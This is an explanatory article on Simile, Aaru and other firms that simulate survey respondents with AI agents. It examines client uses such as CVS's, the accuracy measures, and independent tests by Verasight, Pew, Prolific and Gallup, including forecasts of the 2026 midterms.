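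The hardest case to predict is an event that has not happened yet. Imam used the model to forecast how passengers would respond to a planned metro closure lasting several months. A standard transport-planning formula, which estimates how travel falls as journeys get longer, implied that 9.3 percent of affected riders would change their behavior. Starting from that estimate, the model predicted 11.8 percent, with a stronger response among people under 40. Without the formula, it predicted 45 percent, and its answers barely depended on the length of the delay. Before seeing any data from the closure, Imam published a digital fingerprint of the forecast and its scoring rule, so any later change to either would be detectable.

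## What companies use the simulations for

Most of Simile's customers ask narrower questions than how a city will react when a metro line closes. Park told Latent Space that customers often start with concept testing, or showing people a draft product or message and recording what they think.

CVS Health has published an unusually detailed account of its work with Simile. Its head of customer insights, Srikant Narasimhan, read the paper on the 1,052 Americans and wanted the same for CVS. His cousin knew Park. For a client like CVS, Simile first recruits and questions members of the population the client names, such as people who fill prescriptions, then builds agents to represent them.

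The client's researchers then choose a group of agents in a web application and give them a questionnaire, two versions of a message or a full experiment. Park told Sequoia Capital that general-purpose models help plan the research, while Simile trains its own models where those represent people poorly. It always trains two models, one to predict how a group divides and one to predict individuals.

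At CVS, only Narasimhan's team questions the agents. He told Becker's Health IT podcast that a badly worded question can lead an agent to a misleading answer, as it can with a person. He also said the agents keep up with current events, and that Democrats' agents read Democratic news outlets while Republicans' agents read Republican ones. This could make the agents' politics even more uniform than the Stanford study found, since many real Democrats and Republicans read neither kind of outlet.

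### 400,000 people or 400,000 agents

The Star's *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, said CVS was using 400,000 agentic twins. But in CVS Health's white paper, *The Flight Simulator for Management*, Narasimhan reported 2.9 million responses from more than 400,000 participants. IT Brew's *How CVS Health is exploring digital twin technology* (2026) gave the same number of participants but just over 100,000 agents. The 400,000 therefore seems to count people who supplied data rather than agents.

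The 400,000 people gave 2.9 million responses, or about seven each, so they cannot all have given long interviews. A company can build an agent from seven answers because the underlying model fills in the rest from what it has learned about other people. But that agent would probably be closer to the Stanford study's demographic agents than to its interview agents, and the demographic agents were barely more accurate than always guessing the most common answer.

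The figures also match the dataset behind SOCRATES almost exactly. Kolluri and colleagues collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments, and CVS counts "200-plus behavioral scenarios". This may be a coincidence, since Narasimhan told IT Brew that the responses came from AI-moderated interviews, and Park told Latent Space that Simile does not sell the model it trained on open-science experiments. If CVS's numbers come from that dataset, the 400,000 people were volunteers in academic studies rather than CVS customers, and the number of patients the agents are based on is unknown.

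### Medicines, pets and store shelves

Earlier research at CVS had linked patients' experience of the pharmacy to whether they took their medicine, but had not shown which parts of the experience mattered most. To find out, Narasimhan's team surveyed AI agents simulating people on long-term medication. The team used MaxDiff, a method in which respondents see a series of short lists and pick the most and least important item in each. This forces a ranking, whereas people who rate items one by one often call everything important. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handles medicines correctly came first, followed by conveniences such as easy refills.

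The researchers then questioned agents simulating patients who had not taken their medicine as prescribed. Some of the answers were familiar, such as fear of side effects. Narasimhan told Becker's that another answer, worry about starting a medicine and then being unable to get more of it, was new to CVS. He said CVS's operational data supported this finding.

That support matters because the agents alone could not establish it. Narasimhan argues that agents are especially useful when shame or fear makes real patients hard to interview. But an agent based on a patient's interview lacks whatever the patient was too ashamed to tell the interviewer. Its explanations on those subjects may come instead from the many web pages about why people stop taking medicine. CVS also reports effects on patients' intention to refill but gives no figure for how many more prescriptions they filled.

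Before a national launch of pet prescriptions, the team used agents to study pet owners, developed six concepts from four insights, and tested the concepts on the agents. This took three days instead of the usual two to three months. The agents' responses described giving a pet its medicine as an act of devotion, but also included practical concerns about whether CVS could get the prescription from the vet and explain the side effects. The team might have learned the same things by phoning a dozen pet owners.

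Less is known about the work on stores. Fish.Dog, a competing vendor, quotes a Bloomberg report that CVS uses Simile to "guide decisions about which products to stock and display". This would be among the easiest of CVS's uses to check, because CVS could rearrange the shelves in some randomly chosen stores and see whether sales changed as the agents predicted.

CVS has also had agents go through a customer's experience over simulated days and report how their opinions changed, and it has begun to simulate conversations between customers and staff. In July, Park said Simile planned to develop simulations that run over time, so CVS's versions are presumably early ones. Simulations of whole markets are still only planned.

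### Other clients, concepts and prices

Wealthfront's head of user research, Andrew Crocco, said in a testimonial on Simile's website that the company had expanded the scope of its qualitative research 15 times and that the simulated customers help his team find subjects for further research. Index Ventures' *Simulating Society at Scale* (2026) names Deloitte among the customers using the product "in production, at scale" but does not describe how Deloitte uses it. Fish.Dog also found the logos of the Australian phone company Telstra, the drinks maker Suntory and the Brazilian bank Itaú on Simile's website.

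Companies usually test five to ten ideas at a time. Park told Sequoia Capital that companies could instead test 1,000 ideas on 1,000 subgroups. But the more ideas a company tests, the more likely it is that the top idea ranks first because of an error in the simulation. Suppose exactly 50 percent of customers support each of 1,000 ideas, and the simulation's errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The top idea will score about 76 percent on average, although it is no better than the rest. A company can protect itself by testing the top few ideas on real people.

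Customers also ask about pricing, and these questions are harder for agents than questions about taste. A person who says they would pay $12 loses nothing by being wrong, and the Stanford agents were poor at predicting choices that involved real money. Simile is collecting more suitable data. Park told Latent Space that it runs experiments with real stakes, such as an online shop that delivers what participants buy. Simile has not reported how well its agents predict these purchases.

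### Earnings calls, lawsuits and policies

Public companies hold a quarterly call in which financial analysts question executives about results. Simile builds agents of individual analysts and simulates the conversation so executives can try out different answers. Park said he was surprised by how often customers ask for this.

TBPN Digest's *Simile raises $100M from Index to build society-scale AI simulations* (2026), a summary of an interview with Park, states that Simile predicts eight out of ten questions "on average". In a Bloomberg TV interview that YesPress quotes, Park made the narrower claim that Simile had predicted eight of the ten questions asked on one recent call. Even if the ten questions were independent, eight correct predictions would be consistent with a true success rate of about 49 to 94 percent.

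The claim also depends on how many questions Simile predicted and how closely a prediction had to match the actual question. A list of 50 likely questions will cover most of a call, and a question as general as "How are margins developing?" will match something on nearly every call. The obvious baseline is the previous quarter's transcript, because analysts return to the same subjects. The rehearsal can still help, since an executive who prepares for ten questions and hears eight of them is better off and loses little by preparing for the other two.

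Simile's launch statement also listed modeling litigation outcomes and testing policy changes as uses. Simile named no client, case or result for either. Simulating a jury would be a natural way to model litigation, but jurors deliberate before reaching a verdict, so 12 agents that each predict one person's first opinion would not be enough. "Policy changes" may well mean company policies, such as the benefit designs that CVS tests. Park told Latent Space in August that Simile had not yet worked deeply in politics and wanted to settle on safeguards first.

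### What a TVD of 0.15 allows

Simile uses total variation distance (TVD) to check its simulations of groups. TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the people's percentages and the agents'.

Suppose 47 percent of customers favor a new product and the simulation gives 60 percent. The other 53 percent of customers become 40 percent of agents, so

TVD = ½ × (|0.47 − 0.60| + |0.53 − 0.40|) = 0.13.

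This is below 0.15, the level at which Park considers the evidence quite strong, yet the simulation has turned a minority into a majority.

A company that wants to discard the worst 20 of 30 slogans can tolerate errors of 13 points if the good slogans are far ahead of the bad ones. It can also rank closely matched slogans correctly if the simulation overrates all of them by the same amount. The errors matter when the decision depends on a particular level of support, such as whether a majority of members would accept a new fee, or when two options are nearly tied and the simulation's errors on them differ.

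A low total variation distance (TVD) between simulated and real behavior is most misleading when the behavior is rare. If 10 percent of customers would buy a product and the simulation predicts 20 percent, the TVD is only 0.10, but the company will order twice as much stock as it needs. If 2 percent of people would click on an advertisement, a simulation in which nobody clicks still has an excellent TVD of 0.02.

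Very small surveys can meet the same standard. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, the answers of eight randomly chosen people differ from the population's by an average TVD of 0.14. With five equally popular options, about 30 people are enough. Simile's simulations may do much better than 0.15, but outsiders can't tell unless the company publishes the actual distances.

### The claim of 85 to 99 percent

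Simile's head of product, Mihika Kapoor, told the New York Times that its responses are between 85 and 99 percent accurate, depending on the scenario and the population. Narasimhan told IT Brew that CVS's agents are 85 to 95 percent accurate compared with traditional research. Dina noted that Simile's figures come from the company itself and that the premise is contested.

Neither of them defined accuracy. It could be the share of questions on which an agent gives the same answer as the person it simulates, divided by the share on which people repeat their own answers, as in the original 85 percent figure. It is unlikely to be the first share alone, since the Stanford participants repeated only 81 percent of their answers after two weeks. It could also be 1 minus the TVD. In that case, the bottom of the range would correspond to a TVD of 0.15, which is Simile's threshold, and the simulation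 that put a 47 percent result at 60 percent would count as 87 percent accurate. Or it could be the share of a study's conclusions that the agents reproduce.

CVS's white paper is the closest thing to a client's check of the simulations' accuracy. Narasimhan wrote that in internal tests the agents reproduced known findings with agreement rates "up to 95%", and predicted the direction and relative size of new results before the fieldwork. The 95% is the best result, not the average. CVS also adjusts its agents using past survey responses and test results, and has fed about 50 old studies into them. Agents should be able to reproduce a study they were given, so the agreement is impressive only if CVS held back the studies it tested on, and Narasimhan does not say whether it did. The predictions of new results would be much better evidence, but the white paper gives no numbers for them.

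No client or outside researcher appears to have published a test of the commercial product that includes the questions asked, the results and a comparison with a simple baseline.

Park's comparison with other models is also hard to interpret. He told Latent Space that general-purpose models reach 50 to 60 percent on the general population and sometimes only 20 to 30 percent on niche groups, compared with Simile's 85. Random guessing scores 35 percent on the GSS questions in his own study, so he must have meant a different measure or much harder questions. In the same study, a general-purpose model prompted with interviews and survey answers was more than 85 percent as accurate as people repeating their own answers, so some of Simile's advantage may come from its data about people rather than its models.

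### Compared with a survey or a live advertisement

Narasimhan said research that used to take eight weeks now takes 15 to 20 minutes. That is how long it takes to question existing agents. For a new population, Simile first has to find and interview people, and the client saves more time only as it reuses the agents based on them. Reuse is most attractive for groups such as patients with a rare condition, whom CVS would otherwise have to find again for every study.

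Simile does not publish its prices, so outsiders cannot compare costs. It charges partly by the number of agents, which can range from hundreds of thousands to millions. "The larger the panel, the higher the price," Park told the New York Times. It would be useful for a client to know how many real people those agents are based on.

In an interview for Sequoia Capital, Sonya Huang asked Park why a company should not simply run 1,000 Facebook advertisements and count the clicks. Park answered that simulations can be larger and more representative, because only certain people respond to online experiments. He also said simulations can follow a decision's indirect effects. For example, a successful electric car might change how buyers see the maker's other cars and reduce total sales.

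Running an advertisement shows what real people do, whereas a simulation predicts it, so even a biased sample of real clicks can be better evidence than a balanced sample of predicted ones. Indirect effects are harder to predict than first reactions, and Simile has published no test of how well it predicts them. Simulation has a clearer advantage when a live test would reveal a secret plan or upset patients. CVS still relies on live studies for high-stakes choices and uses the agents to decide what is worth testing.

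### Aaru

Simile's rival Aaru builds its simulated populations from public and licensed records of how people live, work and spend, rather than starting with interviews. TBPN Digest's *Aaru predicts human behavior for Fortune 500s using ground-truth behavioral data* (2026) lists card purchases, election results and insurance records among Aaru's training data. The company's clients include McDonald's and the accounting firm EY, according to Ben's Bites' *A look at Aaru, a startup founded by teens*. The consulting firm Accenture invested in Aaru in 2025 and planned to use Aaru's main model, Lumen, in its own marketing and product development services, according to Daily Research News Online's *Accenture Ventures Backs Synthetic Data Firm Aaru* (2025).

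Aaru's cofounder Ned Koh told Fortune (2026) that companies that train on surveys import the surveys' biases, while behavior is more objective. But card data leaves out people who pay in cash, and a purchase does not show what the buyer would have done at a higher price. Koh did not disclose how Aaru's system works. Aaru's and Simile's data also differ less than their sales pitches suggest, since Simile uses transaction records too, and CVS's agents include spending data.

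One advantage Aaru has over Simile is that a client has published a result. In August 2025, EY had Aaru recreate a survey of 3,600 wealthy investors in more than 30 markets. The fieldwork had taken six months and cost at least a million dollars, while Aaru's simulation took a day. Aaru did not see the survey's results until the simulation was finished. EY reported a median correlation of 90 percent across 53 questions.

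Aaru specifies that this was a Spearman correlation, which compares rankings:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (k(k² − 1)),

where k is the number of options and d is the difference between an option's rank among people and its rank in the simulation (the formula assumes no ties). Suppose people divide 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent among four options, and the simulation gives 70, 15, 10 and 5 percent. The order is the same, so the correlation is a perfect 1, but the TVD is 0.30, twice Simile's limit. In the earlier example, where 47 percent became 60, the TVD was acceptable but the correlation would be −1. A buyer needs both numbers.

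A fair baseline for the EY test would be the previous year's survey, because investors' preferences probably don't change order much in a year. The test is also somewhat at odds with Koh's case against surveys, since a high correlation with a survey shows that Aaru can reproduce what people say, including any bias in their answers.

Koh's company says it tried to simulate President Donald Trump and Jerome Powell, the longtime head of the US central bank, but could not predict what they would do, even with decades of their public statements. The analysts Simile simulates may be easier to predict, because an earnings call allows only a narrow range of questions.

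## Tests of simulated respondents against polls and elections

Simulated political opinions are easier to check than simulated answers to most of the questions Simile's customers ask, because pollsters publish their results and companies rarely publish their market research. Elections also provide results that do not depend on surveys.

Early academic tests were encouraging. In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave a language model short descriptions of thousands of people from a long-running American election survey and had it predict how each had voted. The predictions matched 90 percent of the actual votes, according to Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026). Researchers writing for Harvard's Ash Center also got fairly good poll answers from GPT-3.5.

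Votes are easy to predict, though. Most people vote for the party they identify with, so a description that includes a person's party already contains much of the answer. The elections were also over, so the model could have learned from its training text how each kind of voter had voted.

### Verasight's four experiments

The survey company Verasight has published some of the most detailed tests. It sells surveys of real people, so it would lose business if simulated respondents worked well. But *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) gives the wording and error for every question in its main test, along with an example of the full prompt, so readers can look for flaws in the design.

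In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini received the demographics and party of 1,500 real respondents and predicted their answers to three questions. Its estimate of President Trump's approval rating was off by about 4 points. Other models did worse, with errors of up to 23 points on Trump's approval and the vote for Congress, according to a passage quoted in FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025). On the third question, about relaxing local zoning rules so that developers could build more homes, GPT-4o-mini put the wrong side in the lead.

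The second experiment, Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II*, used GPT-5 and added each person's turnout history and opinion of Trump's tariffs. This improved the prediction for Congress but worsened the one for Trump's approval.

In the third experiment, GPT-5.2 simulated 2,000 people answering 52 questions on health care, education, technology and other subjects. The average error was 14.5 points per answer option. Verasight's *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?* lists the results for each question. When asked how important an undergraduate degree is in today's job market, 43 percent of real respondents and all of the simulated ones chose "somewhat important".

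For the fourth experiment, Morris and colleagues built the best simulation they could and called it THESEUS. They drew 1,000 anonymous adults from census data, which supplied each agent's age, sex, race, education, income and location. Census data don't cover politics, so the researchers used statistical models trained on about 15,000 Verasight interviews to estimate each agent's party, ideology, 2024 vote, view of their own finances and main source of news. GPT-5.4 then gave a probability for each possible answer to 16 questions, and the researchers compared the weighted totals with the real interviewees' answers.

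The average error was 6.6 points per option. The table shows eight of the 16 questions. Its last column gives the errors as total variation distance (TVD), the measure Simile uses, which is the average error times the number of options, divided by two.

| Question | Options | Average error per option | TVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which party's candidate for Congress? | 3 | 1.8 points | 0.03 |
| Approve of Trump's performance? | 3 | 2.1 points | 0.03 |
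| Is the military operation in Iran a good use of tax money? | 3 | 4.6 points | 0.07 |
| Adopt single-payer health care? | 5 | 6.5 points | 0.16 |
| Make Washington, DC, a state? | 3 | 8.8 points | 0.13 |
| Consider a candidate from a new party? | 5 | 10.1 points | 0.25 |
| Cut social spending, borrow or raise taxes? | 4 | 11.0 points | 0.22 |
| How much have you heard about the US strike in Venezuela? | 5 | 12.8 points | 0.32 |

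On the first two questions, THESEUS was about as accurate as a new poll of 1,000 people would have been. Morris and colleagues call this "genuinely impressive", but consider the simulation unreliable on most other subjects. It would look better by Simile's standard of a TVD below 0.15, which it met on 10 of the 16 questions. On one of those ten, statehood for Washington, D.C., the simulation assigned the wrong answer to 13 percent of the public.

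Part of the error may come from the prompt. The researchers told GPT-5.4 that people who follow politics less closely often have no opinion on "policy specifics", and gave DC statehood, budget tradeoffs, third-party reform and deportation as examples. Questions on those four subjects produced four of the five largest errors. If real respondents said "don't know" less often than the prompt suggested, the instructions made the simulation less accurate.

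Morris and colleagues also tried several ways to improve THESEUS. Having the model reason step by step about each agent's background reduced the average error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT with Claude made almost no difference. Adding current news to the prompts made most answers worse, because the agents treated a summary of national opinion as an instruction and all moved toward it. CVS says its agents keep up with the news, but this result suggests that agents given news may not react to it as people would.

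### Why 5,000 agents were no better than 500

Increasing the number of agents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. In a survey of real people, a sample ten times as large would cut the random error by about two thirds.

The difference is between noise and bias. Noise is the luck of the draw: one random sample happens to include a few more Republicans than another. It shrinks as the sample grows, because the accidents cancel out. Bias is an error that pushes every sample in the same direction, so it doesn't cancel. For a yes-or-no question, the typical error is

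√(bias² + p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of respondents who say yes and n is the number of respondents. Suppose the public is evenly split, but the model behind the agents makes them say yes 57 percent of the time, a bias of 7 points.

| Respondents | Typical error, unbiased random sample | Typical error, agents with a 7-point bias |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2.2 points | 7.3 points |
| 5,000 | 0.7 points | 7.0 points |
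| 50,000 | 0.2 points | 7.0 points |

With 50,000 agents, the simulation estimates the model's answer very precisely, but that estimate is still 7 points away from the public's answer. Simile charges more for larger panels, but adding agents does not by itself correct the model's error.

Real polls are also biased when the people who answer differ from the people who don't. A random sample still has the advantage that at least part of its error is known and can be reduced.

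A simulation can give consistent results that are wrong. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), a post on a research group's blog, describes a study in which Jahn, Klinke and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat in three successive weeks. They collected three samples of real people and generated 21 simulated ones with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. The simulated samples could become very good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing people's. A company that checks a simulation by running it twice therefore learns how much the results vary between runs, but not how far they are from real people's answers.

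### Errors within groups

The errors were larger for individual groups, which customers often want to compare. THESEUS was off by an average of 13.8 points for Democrats, 11.7 for Republicans and 10.4 for independents. Its simulated Democrats and Republicans were both too moderate, and these errors partly canceled in the national total.

How the researchers assigned political traits may explain much of this. They used separate statistical models to guess each agent's party, ideology and 2024 vote from its demographics. If the guesses were independent, the simulation would contain too many Democrats who voted for Trump and too many liberal Republicans, and the average views of each party would move toward the middle. Morris and colleagues attribute about 3.6 points of the overall 6.6-point error to guessing these traits, and the rest to the language model. Agents each built from one person's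 interview would not have this problem, because all their traits would come from the same person.

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan organization that surveys the American public, reported on a test of digital twins built from profiles of survey participants (Smith 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). The researchers compared the twins' answers with the results of high-quality polls and concluded that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith 2026), adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. Pew uses simulated answers only for experiments and says it believes measuring public opinion requires talking to the public.

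Verasight's third experiment gives an example of both of Pew's findings. One question was how often, in the past six months, people had found it easy to get the health care they needed. Among real respondents, 40 percent of those with incomes under $50,000 and 50 percent of those with incomes over $150,000 answered "always", a modest difference. No simulated respondents answered "always". All of the poorest group said "sometimes", and 96 percent of the richest said "usually".

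The model apparently treated the reasonable assumption that money makes health care easier to get as a near-perfect rule. It also missed a much larger difference by age. Among real respondents, 67 percent of those aged 65 and over said "always", compared with 27 percent of those under 30. This may be partly because most Americans over 65 have public health insurance through Medicare.

In a broader test, *When LLMs Speak for Groups*, Ratto (2026) prompted three leading models to answer as members of groups defined by sex, age, education, race, income or employment, and compared the results with ten high-quality surveys from the United States and Canada. The models' answers for each group were less accurate than giving every group the survey's average. This is a demanding baseline for predicting opinion, because the average is only available to someone who has already run the survey, but it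 is fair for a customer who wants to know how groups differ, because it assumes that they don't.

Ratto also found that the models were less accurate for people with less education, lower incomes or no work, and for racial and ethnic minorities. The models exaggerated group differences on some topics and understated them on others, and different models sometimes misrepresented the same group in opposite ways. A customer therefore can't correct the results by shrinking every difference by the same amount.

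### The 2026 midterms

The result of a future election cannot be in a model's training data. For the 2026 US Senate elections, Verasight extended its own simulation to individual states and finalized its forecasts for 14 competitive races five weeks before the vote. It drew 1,000 agents per state from a statistical model of the electorate, adjusted to match the 2024 results and Pew's 2026 figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, then estimated how each agent would vote.

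Verasight measured the error in the margin, the gap between the two main candidates. It squared the error in each race, averaged the squares and took the square root, so large errors count more. It used polling averages from the same day for comparison.

| | Simulation | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
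| Winners predicted correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

An error in the margin is about twice the error in each candidate's share of the vote, so the simulation was typically off by about 4 points on the share. The polls were better, but not by much. Most of the difference comes from the simulation's stronger lean toward Republicans. Subtracting each method's average lean from its forecasts would leave errors of

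√(8.3² − 5.7²) = 6.0 points for the simulation and √(6.4² − 3.8²) = 5.1 points for the polls.

Nobody could have made that correction before the election, but it shows that the simulation ranked the races almost as well as the polls did. That ranking is less surprising because the agents came from a model adjusted to the 2024 results, which already reflect most of the partisan differences between states. Predicting what had changed since then was harder. The simulation's largest errors were among young voters, independents and people who had not voted in 2024, whose choices are the hardest to predict from past votes and party loyalty. With only 14 races, chance could also account for some of the gap between the two methods.

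Another simulation of the same midterms erred in the other direction. In *Polling Without People*, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues (2026) gave their agents invented biographies and memories of major events, and showed some of them news. The model then worked through the stages people are thought to follow when answering a survey question. For the House of Representatives, the agents favored Democrats by 18.7 points, compared with 8.7 in the polling average.

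The researchers also ran agents with only demographic facts. Adding the biographies, memories and news correctly moved the result toward Democrats, but much too far. Agents given news leaned further toward Democrats than those without it, though the difference was uncertain.

One simulation was therefore too Republican and the other too Democratic. They covered different elections, and Jonaitis and colleagues compared theirs with polls instead of the final result, but those differences alone can't explain a 10-point gap. A simulation's political bias seems to depend on how its builders describe the voters, as well as on the underlying model. A customer who knows that one company's agents lean left can't assume that another's do too.

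Real polls also had difficulties that year. Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, noted that people are bad at predicting whether they will vote, and that fake respondents, some of them AI, distort cheap online polls that anyone can join, particularly their estimates for young and Hispanic adults. The Pew Research Center calculated that someone with five automated accounts could in theory earn $30,000 a month from such surveys, compared with $22 from a panel like its own, which recruits people at random and limits how many surveys they take. A simulation that closely matches a poll distorted by fake respondents reproduces the distortion.

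### Interviews and company results

None of these tests used Simile's agents. Most of the simulated respondents had demographic facts and a few political traits in their prompts, and some of those traits were guesses. In the Stanford study, agents with interviews and survey answers were about 12 points more accurate than demographic agents at predicting individuals' answers. It is reasonable to expect Simile's agents to do better than THESEUS on subjects their interviews covered. But an interview conducted before a strike in Venezuela would contain no direct evidence of what the person had heard or thought about it.

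The test closest to Simile's method came from Prolific, an online platform that recruits people for surveys and so has the same kind of commercial interest as Verasight. Research Live's *Synthetic respondents can't replace human measurement, finds Prolific study* reports that Prolific's researchers surveyed 996 Americans about politics and consumer preferences, and had an AI interview them. The researchers then simulated the answers using no personal information, demographics alone, or demographics plus the word-for-word interview transcript. They concluded that simulation is suitable for exploring a subject and getting a rough sense of direction, but not for measurement.

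Prolific's researchers also found that simulating people one at a time from their demographics produced three times the error of asking the model how the whole population would divide. Asking for percentages directly avoids the distortion that comes from adding up individual best guesses. Morris and colleagues also used the model's direct estimate in one version of THESEUS, moving the agents' total halfway toward it, and this helped most on difficult questions about recent events. Customers who only want a national percentage may therefore get a worse answer from an elaborate population of agents than from a single well-worded question to a chatbot.

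Companies report better results. StatSocial, which sells digital twins, claims in *How Accurate Are AI Surveys?* an average error of 3.3 points against published figures from Pew, Gallup and Nielsen, about half that of THESEUS. Aaru's match with EY's survey of wealthy investors is better evidence in one respect, because Aaru ran its simulation without seeing the results. StatSocial's benchmarks were already public, so the underlying model may have been trained on some of them. Simile could settle much of the uncertainty about its product by publishing forecasts before a set of polls, as Verasight did before the Senate elections, but it does not appear to have done so.

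### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Simulated respondents have done best on questions that pollsters ask constantly. Thousands of published polls report Trump's approval rating by party, age and race, so a model has plenty of examples to learn from. A founder of the research firm Convergent Opinion told the New Statesman (2026) that simulated respondents might work for a routine market research tracker but could fail on anything novel, such as an election in which the party leaders ran around Westminster in chicken costumes, hitting people.

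Even small changes in wording can make models' answers match people's less closely. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as a Reflection of Human Cognition*, slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research, in which models' ratings had closely matched people's. The match became significantly worse, though the size of the drop varied by model. The earlier success had apparently depended partly on the models' familiarity with the original text.

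Novelty does not explain all the errors, however. THESEUS did fairly well on the recent military operation in Iran and badly on statehood for Washington, DC, which Americans have debated for decades. Opinion on a president's war tends to follow party lines, so the model could roughly estimate the split without having seen a poll on it. Many people have never thought much about statehood, and party predicts their answers less well. Agents seem to need either good data on the question itself or a trait in their prompt that largely determines the answer.

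This limits how useful the accurate results are. A customer can look up Trump's approval rating, but a company with an unfamiliar product has neither old polls nor party loyalty to rely on. Morris and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning a model on new survey data could reduce its errors on new subjects, but point out that somebody would first have to run the survey that the simulation was supposed to replace. A small survey might be enough, since the SOCRATES models improved their predictions of individual answers after training on a tenth of a study's participants. However, nobody has shown that this works for opinion on an event as sudden as the strike in Venezuela.

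## Whether simulated answers can count as public opinion

Gallup, which has polled Americans for about 90 years, is now running its own tests of Simile's agents. *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses* (Marlar and Ritter, May 2026) reported that about 1,000 members of Gallup's panel had given in-depth interviews since the fall of 2025. Agents built from those interviews and from ordinary survey answers predict how people would respond to other questions. Gallup compares the predictions with real panel members' answers, person by person and for the population as a whole.

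For national totals on the questions tested so far, the simulated answers were "close enough" to people's to justify continuing, particularly on subjects near those of the interviews. Gallup gave no figures, so nobody can compare "close enough" with Simile's own threshold or with the errors in Verasight's tests. The work now under way is meant to answer five questions:

- How fast does accuracy fall as questions move away from the interview's subjects?
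- How much does each additional piece of information about a person help?
- Do the agents reproduce known differences between demographic groups?
- Do they do equally well with different question formats and answer scales?
- How quickly do they go out of date?

Good answers would fill most of the gaps in the evidence about Simile's product. Gallup promised to publish its results, but as of early December 2026 it does not appear to have done so.

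Marlar and Ritter say Gallup will not base its published population estimates on simulated responses or replace the people in its tracking surveys with agents. Gallup is open to using agents to try out questions, explore ideas before a full study and model hard-to-reach groups. It calls its validation independent, but it is Simile's partner. Simile was advertising a platform based on Gallup's panel in February, three months before Gallup described any testing, and has invited customers on its website to join a "Simile x Gallup waitlist".

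### The maternal health "poll"

On March 19, 2026, the news site Axios published an interview with the philanthropist Olivia Walton about a campaign to reduce deaths among pregnant women and new mothers. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) reported findings by Aaru, Simile's rival, that a majority of people trust their own doctors and nurses. The story did not mention that Aaru had simulated the people. Axios later added a note describing Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm".

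The documents behind the story made the mistake easy. *Maternal Health Poll* (2026), from Heartland Forward, the think tank that commissioned the work, has "poll" in its title, refers to "respondents" and explains the simulation only at the end. Heartland Forward's press release (2026) described a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults" and stated that nearly 60 percent of Americans "report" direct or secondhand experience of complications in pregnancy or childbirth, although no Americans had reported this in the study.

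The majorities were thin, at 52.6 percent for physicians and 52.1 percent for nurses, and they concerned trusted messengers on maternal health, which is not quite the same as trust in one's own doctor. An error of 3 points would turn both into minorities, and Verasight's best simulation was off by an average of more than 6 points. Heartland Forward included no test of accuracy in its document, but claimed that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, is not subject to bias. Silver Bulletin, the newsletter of the election forecaster Nate Silver, called that idea "frankly preposterous".

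In July, the same campaign paid for a poll of 1,001 registered voters. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 policy proposals had at least 80 percent support. Aaru's simulation had put support for three policies at 76 to 79 percent, so it may have been right about the general mood. But the two studies used different questions, so the poll can't confirm the simulated figures.

### Who claims that agents will replace polls

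Aaru has made the boldest claims. Its cofounder Cameron Fink said in 2024 that "no traditional poll will exist by the time the next general election occurs," according to Silver Bulletin. Pollsters still interviewed voters throughout the 2026 midterms, so the prediction was wrong unless Fink meant the 2028 presidential election. Another cofounder, Ned Koh, has said that Aaru predicts customers' behavior more accurately than companies that talk to their customers directly.

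Simile's public statements are more careful. In its launch statement, Simile compared simulation to a pilot's training or an actor's rehearsal, which comes before the real event and does not replace it. Talk of replacement comes mostly from people describing the company. Gizmodo summed up Simile's idea as "what if we just replaced all that with AI?", meaning opinion polls. Dina wrote that companies survey its twins "instead of running real market research", and the show notes for Park's interview with Latent Space mention "replacing expensive human panels". Simile's lead investor, Index Ventures, called the product "foundational infrastructure for decision-making", which is a large claim but not one about replacing polls or panels.

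The distinction matters less in practice than in theory. If a client runs fewer surveys because it has agents, the agents have replaced those surveys, even if nobody at Simile promised they would.

### The case for simulation

Very few people answer pollsters any more. The share of people who agreed to talk when the Pew Research Center called fell from 36 percent in 1997 to 6 percent in 2018, according to Berger, Schneier and colleagues in *Using AI for Political Polling*. Morris (2026), in *All polls are models now*, cites a current estimate of 1.6 to 3.4 percent for even the most rigorous random-sample surveys. At rates this low, choosing people at random no longer ensures that those who answer resemble those who don't.

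A higher response rate doesn't solve the problem either. The American National Election Study, a long-running academic survey, got 36.7 percent of its sample to take part in 2020 and still had Joe Biden ahead by 11.2 points, when he won by 4.5. Trump supporters had been less likely to take part, even after the researchers adjusted for demographic differences.

Surveys are also slow and expensive. Gligorić's *Valid Survey Response Simulations* says that one costs $20,000 and takes four weeks. Agents answer immediately, any number of times, and a campaign can ask them about slight variations on a policy or narrow the sample to a group as specific as retired married men in rural Illinois.

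The argument is weaker for hard-to-reach groups than it first appears. A task force of AAPOR, the American Association for Public Opinion Research, studied AI in surveys and published its conclusions in spring 2026. The task force's report, by Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research*, suggests that the groups that cost most to reach are probably also the ones that simulations get most wrong. A likely reason is that models have seen less from them. Online panels of easier groups, meanwhile, are still fairly cheap. Simulation may therefore save the most money where its answers are least reliable. (Marlar, who co-chaired the task force, is also one of the two Gallup researchers reporting on Simile.)

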